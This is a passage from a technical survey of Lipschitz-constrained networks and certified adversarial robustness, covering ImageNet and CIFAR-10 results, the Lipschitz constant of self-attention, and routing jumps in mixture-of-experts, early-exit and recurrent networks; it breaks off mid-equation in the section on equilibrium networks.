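The small LipNeXt network is about the same size as BRONet and certifies more images at every radius, so its advantage does not come only from scale. Among networks trained without generated data, AOL still certifies the most images at radius 108/255, but its ordinary accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower than LipNeXt's.

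On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, so no single LipNeXt network has all the scores below.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 98M | None | 36/255 | 47.3 | 35.3 |
| BRONet | 86M | None | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | 2 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | None | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
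| LipNeXt | 2B | None | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51M | None | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | None | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | None | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 36/255, BRONet trained with generated images comes within half a point of the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt network 23 times its size. At radius 1, LipNeXt scores eight points higher than LiResNet, but that LiResNet had only 51 million parameters. Randomized smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certifies more than 50% of images at this radius, but its guarantee is probabilistic and it requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of each image. No later Lipschitz network appears to have beaten LipNeXt's ImageNet scores by December 2026.

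### More parameters or more data?

Larger networks still improve certified accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained networks of different widths on 400 of the 1,000 classes. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers.

On CIFAR-10, the amount of training data seems to be the limit. When trained without generated images, the larger LipNeXt network has higher ordinary accuracy than the small one but certifies fewer images at radii of 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

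*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* tests this explanation. In one experiment, 1-Lipschitz networks trained for 3,000 epochs without augmentation fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly. One of them had nearly perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but all did much worse on test images. Lack of capacity therefore did not limit their test performance at this dataset size. In another experiment, with computation held fixed, each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less.

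The paper also proves that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Suppose each input has 20 coordinates of ±1 and one tiny coordinate whose sign is the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the 20 large coordinates. A classifier that reads the tiny coordinate is always right, but an attacker can erase that coordinate. A robust classifier has to learn the label separately for each of the roughly one million combinations of the large coordinates. With 50,000 examples, it sees at most 5% of them and can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most about 52%.

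CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Principal component analysis orders the directions in the data by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 together hold only about 2% of the variance. Given only these directions, an ordinary network still reaches 85% accuracy, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network reaches 9% certified robust accuracy. Ordinary networks can use these faint patterns, but small perturbations can erase them.

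Generated images can partly replace real ones. For BRONet on CIFAR-10, adding 4 million of them raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. The added images were about 80 times the size of the original dataset, so each doubling of the data added only a little over 1 point on average. Gains are expected to shrink as accuracy rises, and generated images may be of lower quality than real ones. They can also bring in information from outside the original dataset. For an earlier certified network, the researchers filtered the generated images with a model trained on 940 million other images.

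### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks are hard to compare with certified networks because researchers usually test them in ℓ∞ at 8/255, which on a CIFAR image allows ℓ2 changes about 12 times as large as 36/255. The adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues was 43.5% accurate under such an attack, while LipNeXt's 73.2% is for the much smaller ℓ2 changes. The 43.5% is also an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas LipNeXt's score is a lower limit.

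SortNet's certificates are for ℓ∞, so they allow a closer comparison. Its certified robust accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255 is only about three points below what Yang and colleagues' network scores under attack. That network dates from 2020, however, and later ones do better. Adversarial training is also hard to scale. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* cites a 2024 study of ℓ∞ robustness by Bartoldson and colleagues, who concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take much more computation than training a recent large language model.

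## Attention, whose weights depend on the input, from 2020

After training, each linear layer in the networks above multiplies every input by the same matrix, so a bound on that matrix holds for all inputs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, also use self-attention, a layer that computes its matrix from the input. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that the standard form of this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have since tried to replace it with a Lipschitz version, or to bound its Lipschitz constant on the inputs that occur in practice.

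### How self-attention works

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. A token usually stands for a word or part of a word in text, or a small patch of an image. Self-attention lets information pass between tokens by replacing each one with a weighted average of all of them.

For tokens x₁ to x_n, the layer first computes a score for every pair,

s_ij = (Qx_i) · (Kx_j) / √k,

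where Q and K are trained matrices and k is the number of entries in Qx_i. The vector Qx_i is the query of token i, and Kx_j is the key of token j. A softmax then turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

P_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im).

The output for token i is V · Σ_j P_ij x_j, where V is a third trained matrix. If P_ij is large, token i is said to attend to token j. Most transformers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs with another matrix. Models that generate text use masked attention, where each token averages only over itself and earlier tokens.

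The matrices Q, K and V are fixed after training, but the attention weights P depend on the input, so moving a token changes both the vectors being averaged and their weights. If P were fixed, the layer would be linear and its Lipschitz constant would be a spectral norm.

### Why the constant is infinite

Kim and colleagues' proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and Q, K and V are all 1. The score of a pair is then x_i · x_j. If x_i = 0, all of its scores are 0, every token gets a weight of 1/n, and the output is the plain average of the tokens. The derivative of this output with respect to x_i is

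1/n + Var(x₁, …, x_n),

where Var is the variance of the tokens. The term 1/n comes from moving x_i inside the average, and the variance comes from the change in the weights. Since the tokens can be spread out as far as one likes, the derivative has no upper limit.

Take the tokens 0, t and −t. Their variance is 2t²/3, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

1/3 + 2t²/3.

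This is about 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. At t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its weights from one third each to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and its output from 0 to 57.5.

The proof covers every ℓp distance and tokens of any dimension, provided that the trained matrices are not zero. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not change the result. Kim and colleagues also expected such steep slopes to make training unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

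*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced LiResNet, attributes this to the softmax. But the softmax itself has a small Lipschitz constant, which Nair (2025) proved is ½ in every ℓp distance in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*. Many earlier papers had used 1, and one had used ¼.

The proof starts from the softmax's Jacobian. For output weights p₁ to p_n, its diagonal entries are p_i(1 − p_i) and the others are −p_i p_j. The absolute entries in row i therefore add up to

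p_i(1 − p_i) + p_i · Σ_{j≠i} p_j = 2p_i(1 − p_i),

which is at most ½. The largest row sum gives the constant for ℓ∞. The matrix is symmetric, so the largest column sum, which gives the constant for ℓ1, is the same. An interpolation inequality then extends the limit of ½ to every ℓp in between. No smaller constant works, because the slope approaches ½ when two scores are equal and all others are far lower.

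The infinite constant comes from multiplying tokens by each other. In the example, moving the first token by δ changes its scores by ±tδ. The softmax passes a fraction of this change to the weights, which multiply tokens of size t. The effect on the output therefore grows as t².

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in the score with a negative squared distance,

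s_ij = −‖Qx_i − Kx_j‖² / √k.

Distant tokens now get exponentially small attention weights, which shrink faster than t² grows. With the tokens 0, t and −t and unit weights, the derivative of the first output is almost exactly 1 at t = 10, because the first token attends only to itself. The derivative is at most about 1.65 for any t.

This works only if Q and K are the same matrix. Suppose Q = 2 and K = 1, and the tokens are t and 3t. The first token's query is 2t, halfway between the keys t and 3t, so each token gets a weight of ½ however far apart they are. The derivative is ½ + 3t², which is again unbounded. If Q = K, each token's query equals its own key, so distant tokens get little weight. The layer must also multiply by an extra matrix built from Q, which Kim and colleagues expected to do little harm.

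The resulting bound is finite but grows with the number of tokens n, roughly like log n in ℓ∞ and √n · log n in ℓ2. For one head with one-dimensional tokens and unit weights, the bound is 11.5 in ℓ∞ and 115 in ℓ2 for 100 tokens, and 18.7 and 591 for 1,000. Kim and colleagues searched for the steepest slope in ℓ∞ at lengths from 100 to 1,000 tokens. The steepest slope they found grew at about the same rate as the bound, so the true Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ also seems to grow logarithmically, although the bound may be too high by a constant factor.

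They measured how these changes affected a language model that predicts text one character at a time. Switching to distances hardly affected the test loss, and using the same matrix for queries and keys raised it slightly. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound raised the loss more, but made deeper networks trainable. With a fixed learning rate, the best loss was 1.017 for dot-product attention (8 layers), 1.008 for distance-based attention (12 layers) and 1.029 for the version divided by its bound (16 layers). Dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers.

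Robustness certificates need a small Lipschitz constant for the whole network, which is harder to achieve. *CertViT* (2023) adapts distance-based attention to vision transformers, including ones already trained with dot products. It reports that simply forcing the constant down makes learning difficult and leaves ordinary and certified accuracy very low.

### LipsFormer

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which takes each token separately, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. As Brau and colleagues point out, its gain grows without limit as the token's variance approaches zero. Without the learned scale and offset, for example, it turns (1.001, 0.999) into (1, −1) and (0.999, 1.001) into (−1, 1), so the outputs are 1,000 times as far apart as the inputs.

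Kim and colleagues nevertheless give a finite Lipschitz bound for layer normalisation. This is possible if the formula adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, as most programs do. The gain is then at most 1/√ε, which is still about 316 for ε = 0.00001.

*LipsFormer* (2023) changes several parts of a vision transformer. It replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean cannot push two tokens further apart. LipsFormer also multiplies the output of each residual branch by a small learned factor.

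Its attention layer rescales queries and keys to length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The scores then lie between −τ and τ for a chosen number τ, however large the tokens are. Rescaling has the same weakness as layer normalisation, because a tiny change can reverse the direction of a vector close to zero. The formula therefore also includes a constant ε, and the Lipschitz bound is proportional to 1/√ε.

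The bound also grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 128 tokens, τ = 12, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the original formula gives a bound of about 393 million for a single attention layer. Nair's sharper constant for the softmax reduces this to about 198 million.

LipsFormer did make training more stable. Two small versions reached 82.7% and 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet without the usual warmup, in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually. Both are far more accurate than the certified ImageNet networks, but LipsFormer's bound is too large to certify anything useful. Its training does not limit the weight matrices, and the official code sets ε to 0, which may leave the network with no finite bound.

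### 1-Lipschitz attention

*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) aims for a Lipschitz constant of 1. It makes all the linear maps in the attention layer orthogonal and bounds the softmax part by a weighted sum of the constants of its elements. On several language tasks, the resulting transformer gives deterministic certificates that are better than earlier ones for transformers.

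Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the same kind of short gradient step on a convex function as the convex potential layer. Their layer updates a token x using a set of context tokens y₁ to y_n:

x − η · Σ_j p_j Ay_j, with p_j proportional to exp(x · Ay_j),

where A is a trained matrix and η is the step size. The Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay_j under the weights p_j. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest ‖Ay_j‖². If η is at most 2 divided by that largest value, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x.

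With A = 1 and the context tokens 0, t and −t, the largest allowed step is 2/t². The variance at x = 0 is 2t²/3, so the derivative there is 1 − (2/t²)(2t²/3) = −1/3 for every t. The step shrinks as t grows, which cancels the growth in variance that makes the derivative of standard attention unbounded.

This guarantee assumes that the context stays fixed. In self-attention, each token is part of the context of the others, so an attacker who changes one token also changes their context. Furuya and colleagues prove that the layer is Lipschitz in the context too, but with a constant that depends on the range of the tokens and may exceed 1. They also prove that networks of such layers can approximate any scalar-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any number of tokens. In practice, the allowed step size depends on the range of each layer's inputs,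 which they say is hard to estimate precisely.

They also cite a 2026 conference submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, with a different 1-Lipschitz attention layer based on convex functions. Judging by its title, the bound does not grow with the number of tokens.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Standard attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its input tokens are bounded. In most transformers they are, because a normalisation layer comes before each attention layer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that the set of possible inputs is finite in practice, and therefore bounded.

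Kim and colleagues had warned that a finite Lipschitz constant can still be too large to be useful. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that if every token vector has norm at most R, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of self-attention on n tokens is at most C√n, where C depends on R and the trained matrices. For sequences of reasonable length, the Lipschitz constant does grow like √n. Similar bounds hold for masked attention.

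A simple case shows where √n comes from. Suppose the tokens are single numbers, the trained matrices are 1, one token is at 10 and all the others are at 5. A token at 5 weights the token at 10 about 72 billion (e²⁵) times as heavily as it weights any other token, so every output is nearly a copy of the token at 10. Moving that token by δ moves all n outputs by about δ, a combined ℓ2 change of about √n · δ, which is 10δ for 100 tokens and 100δ for 10,000.

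The growth stops when the sequence is so long that one token can no longer dominate. If one token is at 4 and the others are at 2, the ratio of the weights is only e⁴, or about 55, so a single token at 4 has little influence among thousands at 2. Keeping the same influence would require the number of tokens at 4 to grow in proportion to n, and moving them all would take a correspondingly larger change to the input. The ratio of output change to input change then no longer depends on n.

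Castin and colleagues call this the mean-field regime and analyse it by treating the sequence as a distribution of tokens. An earlier bound for this regime does not depend on n but grows like R² · exp(CR²). They proved that this bound cannot be improved much, because some distributions produce growth of the same form, with a constant of at least C/16 in the exponent.

Large tokens are less of a problem in typical cases. Castin and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of tokens n and a very large R, the local constant is at most C√n, where C does not depend on R, except on a set of configurations with probability zero. When the scores are far apart, the softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token, and a small change to the input does not change which token that is. Tied scores are an exception, and a worst-case bound still has to cover them. For example, the first token's scores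 are tied when the tokens are 0, t and −t. If t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.5 reduces the derivative from 6,667 to almost zero.

Castin and colleagues then measured local constants in the attention layers of BERT and GPT-2. On real text, the constants grew roughly like n^(1/4), so a sequence 16 times as long roughly doubled them. On inputs constructed to make the layer as sensitive as possible, they grew like √n, so the same increase in length quadrupled them. These inputs were vectors fed directly into the attention layer and need not correspond to any sentence.

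A bound on attention alone does not cover the normalisation before it. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides each token by its length and then rescales it. The division multiplies small changes to a token x by up to 1/‖x‖, so a bound covering both steps needs a lower limit on token length as well as an upper one.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a tighter local bound that depends on how a token divides its attention. The spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian approaches ½ as two tokens come to share all the weight equally. The norm is 0.01 if the weight is spread evenly over 100 tokens, and close to zero if one token gets nearly all of it. They also proposed JaSMin, a training penalty on this norm that lowers the local constant of each attention block. Like the earlier Jacobian penalties, JaSMin acts only at the training inputs.

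### Transformers trained with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weights of a whole language model throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by k instead of √k. As in Parseval networks, they also replaced each residual connection with a weighted average,

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

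where N is the number of residual connections. After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap.

They measured a token by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is its length divided by the square root of its number of entries, and a sequence by the RMS size of its largest token. This avoids the factor √n because, even if all the other tokens copy one token, changing that token moves no single output further than the token itself moved. The cap on the weight matrices uses the same units.

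A small three-layer model trained on Shakespeare's text, with a Lipschitz bound below 2, reached a validation loss of 1.29. A published baseline reached 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues note that it may not have been tuned carefully.

They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on text from the internet. For each model, the table gives the share of next tokens it predicted correctly and its largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

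| Model | Weight cap | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Enforced bound | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Enforced bound | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Enforced bound | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer design | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

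The model with a bound of 10 was about half as accurate as the baseline. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a distance of about 10⁻²⁶³.

The bound grew so large because the calculation compounds two kinds of growth. It first limits how large the activations could become at each layer. With a cap of 1, their RMS size never exceeds 1. With a cap of 16, the two matrices in a feed-forward block (the ordinary layers between attention layers) could enlarge them by a factor of 16 · 16/1.13, or about 227. The 1.13 is there because Newhouse and colleagues scaled down the activation function to give it a constant of 1. Because the network has 24 residual connections, the weighted average reduces this growth, but the limit on the activations still rises about tenfold per block.

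The calculation then bounds each layer's sensitivity. For attention, this bound includes the size of the values (the tokens after multiplication by V) times the size of the queries or keys, so it grows with the square of the activations. If the activations could reach 10¹⁰, one attention layer could contribute a factor of 10²⁰ or more. The layers' factors multiply, so the exponent of the final bound grows roughly with the square of the depth.

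The measured activations stayed small because real inputs do not trigger the worst case at every layer. The calculation is therefore loose in the same way as the product bound, and attention makes it looser. But small activations on 393,000 tokens do not prove that the network's true Lipschitz constant is small, since an unusual input could produce larger ones. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter bounds to future work.

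The weight caps still helped in training, since the capped networks trained stably while a version without layer normalisation or caps diverged. The figure for LipsFormer is less reliable. Newhouse and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁶ to make its bound finite, but they used 128, the size of an attention head, where LipsFormer's formula needs the number of tokens. For sequences longer than 128 tokens, the bound would be even larger than 10¹³⁰.

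### Certified radii by late 2026

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with deterministic certificates for images at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They considered Lipschitz transformers more suitable for stabilising training than for certification.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* tests several transformers built entirely from Lipschitz parts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None had higher certified robust accuracy than LiResNet in the same configuration. The paper concludes that the bounds for the available attention layers are not tight enough.

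Some designers keep the layout of a vision transformer but leave out attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) shifts some channels to neighbouring positions instead, because the bound for distance-based attention depends on the size of the input and is hard to tighten. LipNeXt also uses shifts. Randomized smoothing, which needs no Lipschitz constant, can certify a transformer with ordinary attention.

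## Networks whose path or length changes with the input, from 2020

In a sparse mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Designers use these layers so that a network can have many parameters but compute with only a few of them at a time. A tiny change to the input can switch it to different experts, so the weights applied to it can change abruptly, whereas attention weights change gradually.

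Many large open-weight language models route this way, including Mixtral, OLMoE, Qwen2-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE (listed in *L2R*, Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026). Later and larger examples include DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and Kimi K2, which uses 8 of 384.

### Soft and hard routing

Suppose there are two experts, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1. With soft routing, the layer averages them. If the first gets the weight p = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), the output is

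p − (1 − p) = tanh(kx/2),

which has a slope of k/2 at the boundary x = 0. The number k sets how sharply the router switches. With hard routing, the layer uses only the expert with the larger weight, so the output jumps from −1 to +1 at x = 0. Between x = −0.001 and x = 0.001 it changes by 2, which is 1,000 times the distance. Closer points give even larger ratios, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

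Puigcerver and colleagues bounded the gradient of a soft mixture of experts f₁ to f_E. If expert i has Lipschitz constant L_i and weight p_i(x), then

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ Σ_i p_i(x) · L_i + ‖ Σ_i p_i(x) · f_i(x) · (s_i − s̄(x)) ‖.

Here s_i is the vector that the router multiplies by the input to score expert i, and s̄(x) is the average of these vectors under the weights p_i(x). The first term comes from the experts and the second from the change in their weights. The second term is zero where one expert has all the weight, and it is ¼ · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖ where two experts have equal weight. In the example, the experts differ by 2 and the router vectors by k, which gives k/2 again.

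Puigcerver and colleagues argue that large inputs do not usually make the second term large, because the router then gives nearly all the weight to one expert. The exception is an input that grows along the boundary between experts. If the experts output x₂ and −x₂ and the router's weights depend only on x₁, the output is tanh(kx₁/2) · x₂. Its slope with respect to x₁ at x₁ = 0 is kx₂/2, which grows without limit as x₂ grows. As in attention, the layer multiplies one part of the input by a weight that depends on another part.

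### When experts lower the constant

The first term can favour mixtures. Puigcerver and colleagues compared one linear model with E linear experts under a fixed routing, assuming that the data lie in E orthogonal subspaces, each with its own expert. The single model's weight vector is then the sum of the experts' weight vectors. If each expert's vector has length 1, the sum has length √E, so each expert's Lipschitz constant is 1/√E times the single model's. The Bubeck–Sellke lower bound falls by the same factor when a model has E times as many parameters.

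The comparison leaves out pairs of inputs that go to different experts. For example, if two experts have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first maps the point (1, 0) to 1 and the second maps (0, −1) to −1. The outputs differ by 2 and the points are √2 apart, so the ratio is √2, the same as the single model's Lipschitz constant. The advantage therefore disappears with two experts, and with 32 it shrinks from a factor of 5.7 to 4.

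The advantage can also reverse. If two experts receive opposite inputs with the same labels, the best single linear model has all its weights at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but it does not fit the data.

### Attacks on a vision transformer with experts

Puigcerver and colleagues then attacked ImageNet networks that use hard routing. They compared an ordinary vision transformer with one in which every second feed-forward layer had 32 experts, two of which processed each token. The network with experts had an error of 17.8% on unperturbed images, against 19.3% for the ordinary one, and its error stayed lower over a wide range of attack sizes. It used more computation per image (12.4 billion operations instead of 8.9 billion), but a larger ordinary network needed 17.9 billion to roughly match it.

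The attacks often changed the routing. The researchers measured the rate of change as 1 minus the overlap between the experts selected before and after an attack. In one layer, this rate reached about 0.2 under projected gradient descent and about 0.5 under a stronger attack. The rate would be 0.5 if three quarters of the tokens had one of their two experts swapped.

Since accuracy held up anyway, Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts give similar outputs near the router's boundaries, which would keep the jumps there small. Consistent with this, after training on ImageNet, all networks with more than two experts were about equally accurate under attack, which suggests that many experts were redundant.

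### Weak routers or weak experts?

Other researchers found mixtures harder to defend. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested a ResNet-18 in which a router chooses a subset of the channels in each convolutional layer. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this network was 44.9% accurate under attack, compared with 48.0% for an ordinary network the size of a single path.

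To find out why, they first trained only the router adversarially. This raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 37.6%. For 76.3% of the test images, the attack failed to change any choice of expert, but it still changed the prediction on more than half of those images. Training the experts as well made the predictions more robust but the routing less robust. Alternating between training the router and training the experts raised accuracy under attack to 51.8%, slightly above the 50.1% of the full-size ordinary network.

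Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked the router and the experts separately in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, as did Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*. Both teams used four complete networks as experts and sent each input to one of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent under attacks that could change each input value by up to 8/255. The image model had ordinary training on CIFAR-10, and the video model had adversarial training on UCF-101, a dataset of human actions.

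| Target of the attack | Image model | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 52.5 | 22.1 |
| Experts | 3.1 | 32.0 |
| Router | 54.7 | 42.2 |
| Router, steered to its lowest-ranked expert | Not tested | 18.1 |
| Whole model and steered router together | Not tested | 5.0 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues concluded that experts are much weaker than routers. Their figures also show that the attack on the whole image model was a poor test. Every perturbation acts on the full model, whichever part it targets, so the attack on the experts proves that the model's robust accuracy is at most 3.1%. The attack on the whole model therefore missed most of the adversarial examples. In the video results, the router likewise looked fairly robust until the attack steered inputs to the router's worst choice.

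These results do not directly contradict those of Puigcerver and colleagues. In their transformer, a routing change swaps part of one layer for one token, but here it replaces the entire network. They also did not try to steer tokens to the worst expert, so the accuracies they report under attack may be too high.

Wang and colleagues also trained their video model against the joint attack, which raised its accuracy under that attack to 34.0%. They report that its "Lipschitz constant" fell from 596 to 2.3. They estimated it from the output changes that the attack found, so the estimate cannot be an upper bound. With hard routing, the true constant is infinite unless the experts' outputs match exactly at every routing boundary.

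### Certifying a prediction across a jump

Zhang, Xu and colleagues derived a certified radius for a mixture,

min over k ≠ y of (F_y(x) − F_k(x)) / Σ_i (r_i · M_i + a_i(x) · L_i),

where a_i(x) is the weight of expert i, r_i the Lipschitz constant of that weight, M_i a limit on the expert's output and L_i the expert's constant. It does not apply to the models they tested, because hard routing has no finite r_i. The denominator also counts only the fall in the winning score and not the rise in a rival's, so the radius can be twice as large as it should be. Their formula for a combination of two mixtures does count both movements.

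A prediction can still be certified when the network has no Lipschitz constant. In these models, each expert is a complete classifier. If every expert picks the same class at x, and expert i has margin M_i and Lipschitz constant L_i, then no perturbation smaller than the smallest M_i/(√2 · L_i) can change the prediction, whichever expert the router picks after the perturbation. Computing this certificate requires running every expert, or at least every one the router could pick within that radius.

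The training method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues adds a penalty that keeps the router's second choice of expert stable under attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, from 53.7% with ordinary adversarial training. The gain may be smaller against stronger attacks, since the accuracy of a related model that adds an ordinary mixture fell from 74.6% to 54.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

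The other option is to certify the routing. A linear router scores expert i above expert j as long as its input moves by less than (z_i − z_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖₂, where z_i and z_j are the experts' scores and w_i and w_j are the router's weight vectors for them. In a language model, this has to hold for every token at every layer that has a router. A text of 1,000 tokens in a model with 16 of these layers involves 16,000 routing decisions, and the decision closest to changing can limit the certified radius for the whole text.

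### How close inputs lie to a jump

Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, studied where these jumps occur. If a router selects the k highest-scoring experts, a jump can occur where the scores ranked k and k + 1 are equal. They call a tie between n + 1 experts a discontinuity of order n, so a tie between two experts has order 1. In a large ball of radius R, the share of the volume within ε of an order-n discontinuity shrinks like (ε/R)ⁿ, so almost all inputs near a jump are near a tie between only two experts.

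The share near a simple tie can still be large, because the constants in this result grow with the dimension. OLMoE's routers take 2,048-dimensional inputs. In a ball of radius R in that many dimensions, about 35% of the volume lies within R/100 of a flat boundary through the centre.

Tran Huu and colleagues also proved that an input moving at random eventually reaches a boundary, and that the first one it reaches is almost surely a simple tie. Once its typical movement towards the nearest boundary equals the distance to that boundary, the chance that it has already crossed one is at least 32%. In 2,048 dimensions, the input will by then be about 45 times that distance from its starting point. An attacker can move it straight to the boundary instead, but Tran Huu and colleagues leave such deliberate perturbations to future work.

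They removed the jumps by letting experts enter gradually. If an unselected expert's score comes within ε of the lowest selected score, the layer includes that expert with a small weight that grows to the full value as the gap closes. The layer then uses 2.5 experts on average instead of the usual two. On the WikiText-103 language benchmark, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 35.5 to 34.4, and on an attacked version of the text it fell from 44.2 to 42.9.

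A continuous layer can still be very steep. In the example with outputs +1 and −1, the output now rises from −1 to 1 as the difference in router scores, kx, goes from −ε to ε. The average slope over that range is k/ε. For k = 1 and ε = 0.1 this is 10, compared with 0.5 for soft routing. Randomized smoothing also removes the jumps and gives a bound that does not depend on the router.

L2R instead bounds the router's scores. It computes each score from the angle between the input and an expert's learned vector, and limits the influence of their lengths. The resulting Lipschitz bound excludes inputs close to zero, where small changes in the input can change the angle sharply, as in LipsFormer. The layer still selects the top-scoring experts, so its output jumps when experts tie for selection, however smooth the scores are.

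Yang, Togo and colleagues tested the routing in OLMoE by adding a little random noise to the router's inputs. The first choice of expert stayed the same for 97.4% of tokens with the usual router and 98.5% with theirs. If changes in the 16 layers were independent, the chance that a token's first choice changes in at least one layer would be 34% with the usual router and 22% with theirs. They did not test deliberate attacks on the routing.

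### Early exit

An early-exit network has extra classifiers at intermediate layers. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns its prediction and skips the remaining layers. This saves computation on easy inputs, but the confidence threshold makes the output jump, much as a hard router does. If an early classifier assigns 90.1% confidence to "cat" and the threshold is 90%, a slight perturbation can send the image on to a later classifier that outputs "dog".

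With two classes, 90% confidence corresponds to a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, between the scores. Suppose the gap at the first exit is 3 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first classifier's answer cannot change within a distance of 3, but the network is certain to stop there only within 0.8, where the gap stays above 2.2. If the only later classifier gives the same answer with a gap of 2 and a constant of 1, the prediction cannot change within a distance of 2, because both classifiers agree within that distance. Computing this certificate requires running the later layers that the early exit was meant to skip.

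An attacker may also try to increase the network's computation instead of changing its answer. An input that keeps every early classifier just below its exit threshold forces the network to use its full depth, and certifying that the predicted class will not change does not prevent this.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same layer at every step of a sequence,

h_t = φ(W · h_{t−1} + U · x_t + b),

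where x_t is the input at step t and h_t is a state that carries information forward. If φ has a constant of 1, each step multiplies a change in the state by at most ‖W‖₂. With ‖W‖₂ = 1.1, the bound after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With ‖W‖₂ = 0.9 it is 0.00003.

An attacker can also change the input at every step. If each change reaches the state with size ε, the changes add up to at most

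ε · (1 + ‖W‖₂ + ‖W‖₂² + …).

For ‖W‖₂ = 0.9, this bound never exceeds 10ε, however long the sequence. After 100 steps, it is 100ε for ‖W‖₂ = 1 and about 138,000ε for ‖W‖₂ = 1.1. A certificate for short sequences may therefore fail for longer ones unless ‖W‖₂ is below 1. With ‖W‖₂ = 0.9, though, an input from 100 steps earlier has almost no effect on the network's current state. An orthogonal W preserves old information, but the bound then grows with sequence length.

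Many recurrent networks also have gates, which multiply the state by numbers computed from the input. The effect of a change in a gate is proportional to the state it multiplies. In an LSTM, a common design, parts of the state can grow with every step, so a bound requires a limit on the length of the sequence or the size of the state.

### Equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network has no fixed number of layers. It looks for a state z that the layer leaves unchanged,

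z = φ(W · z + U · x + b),

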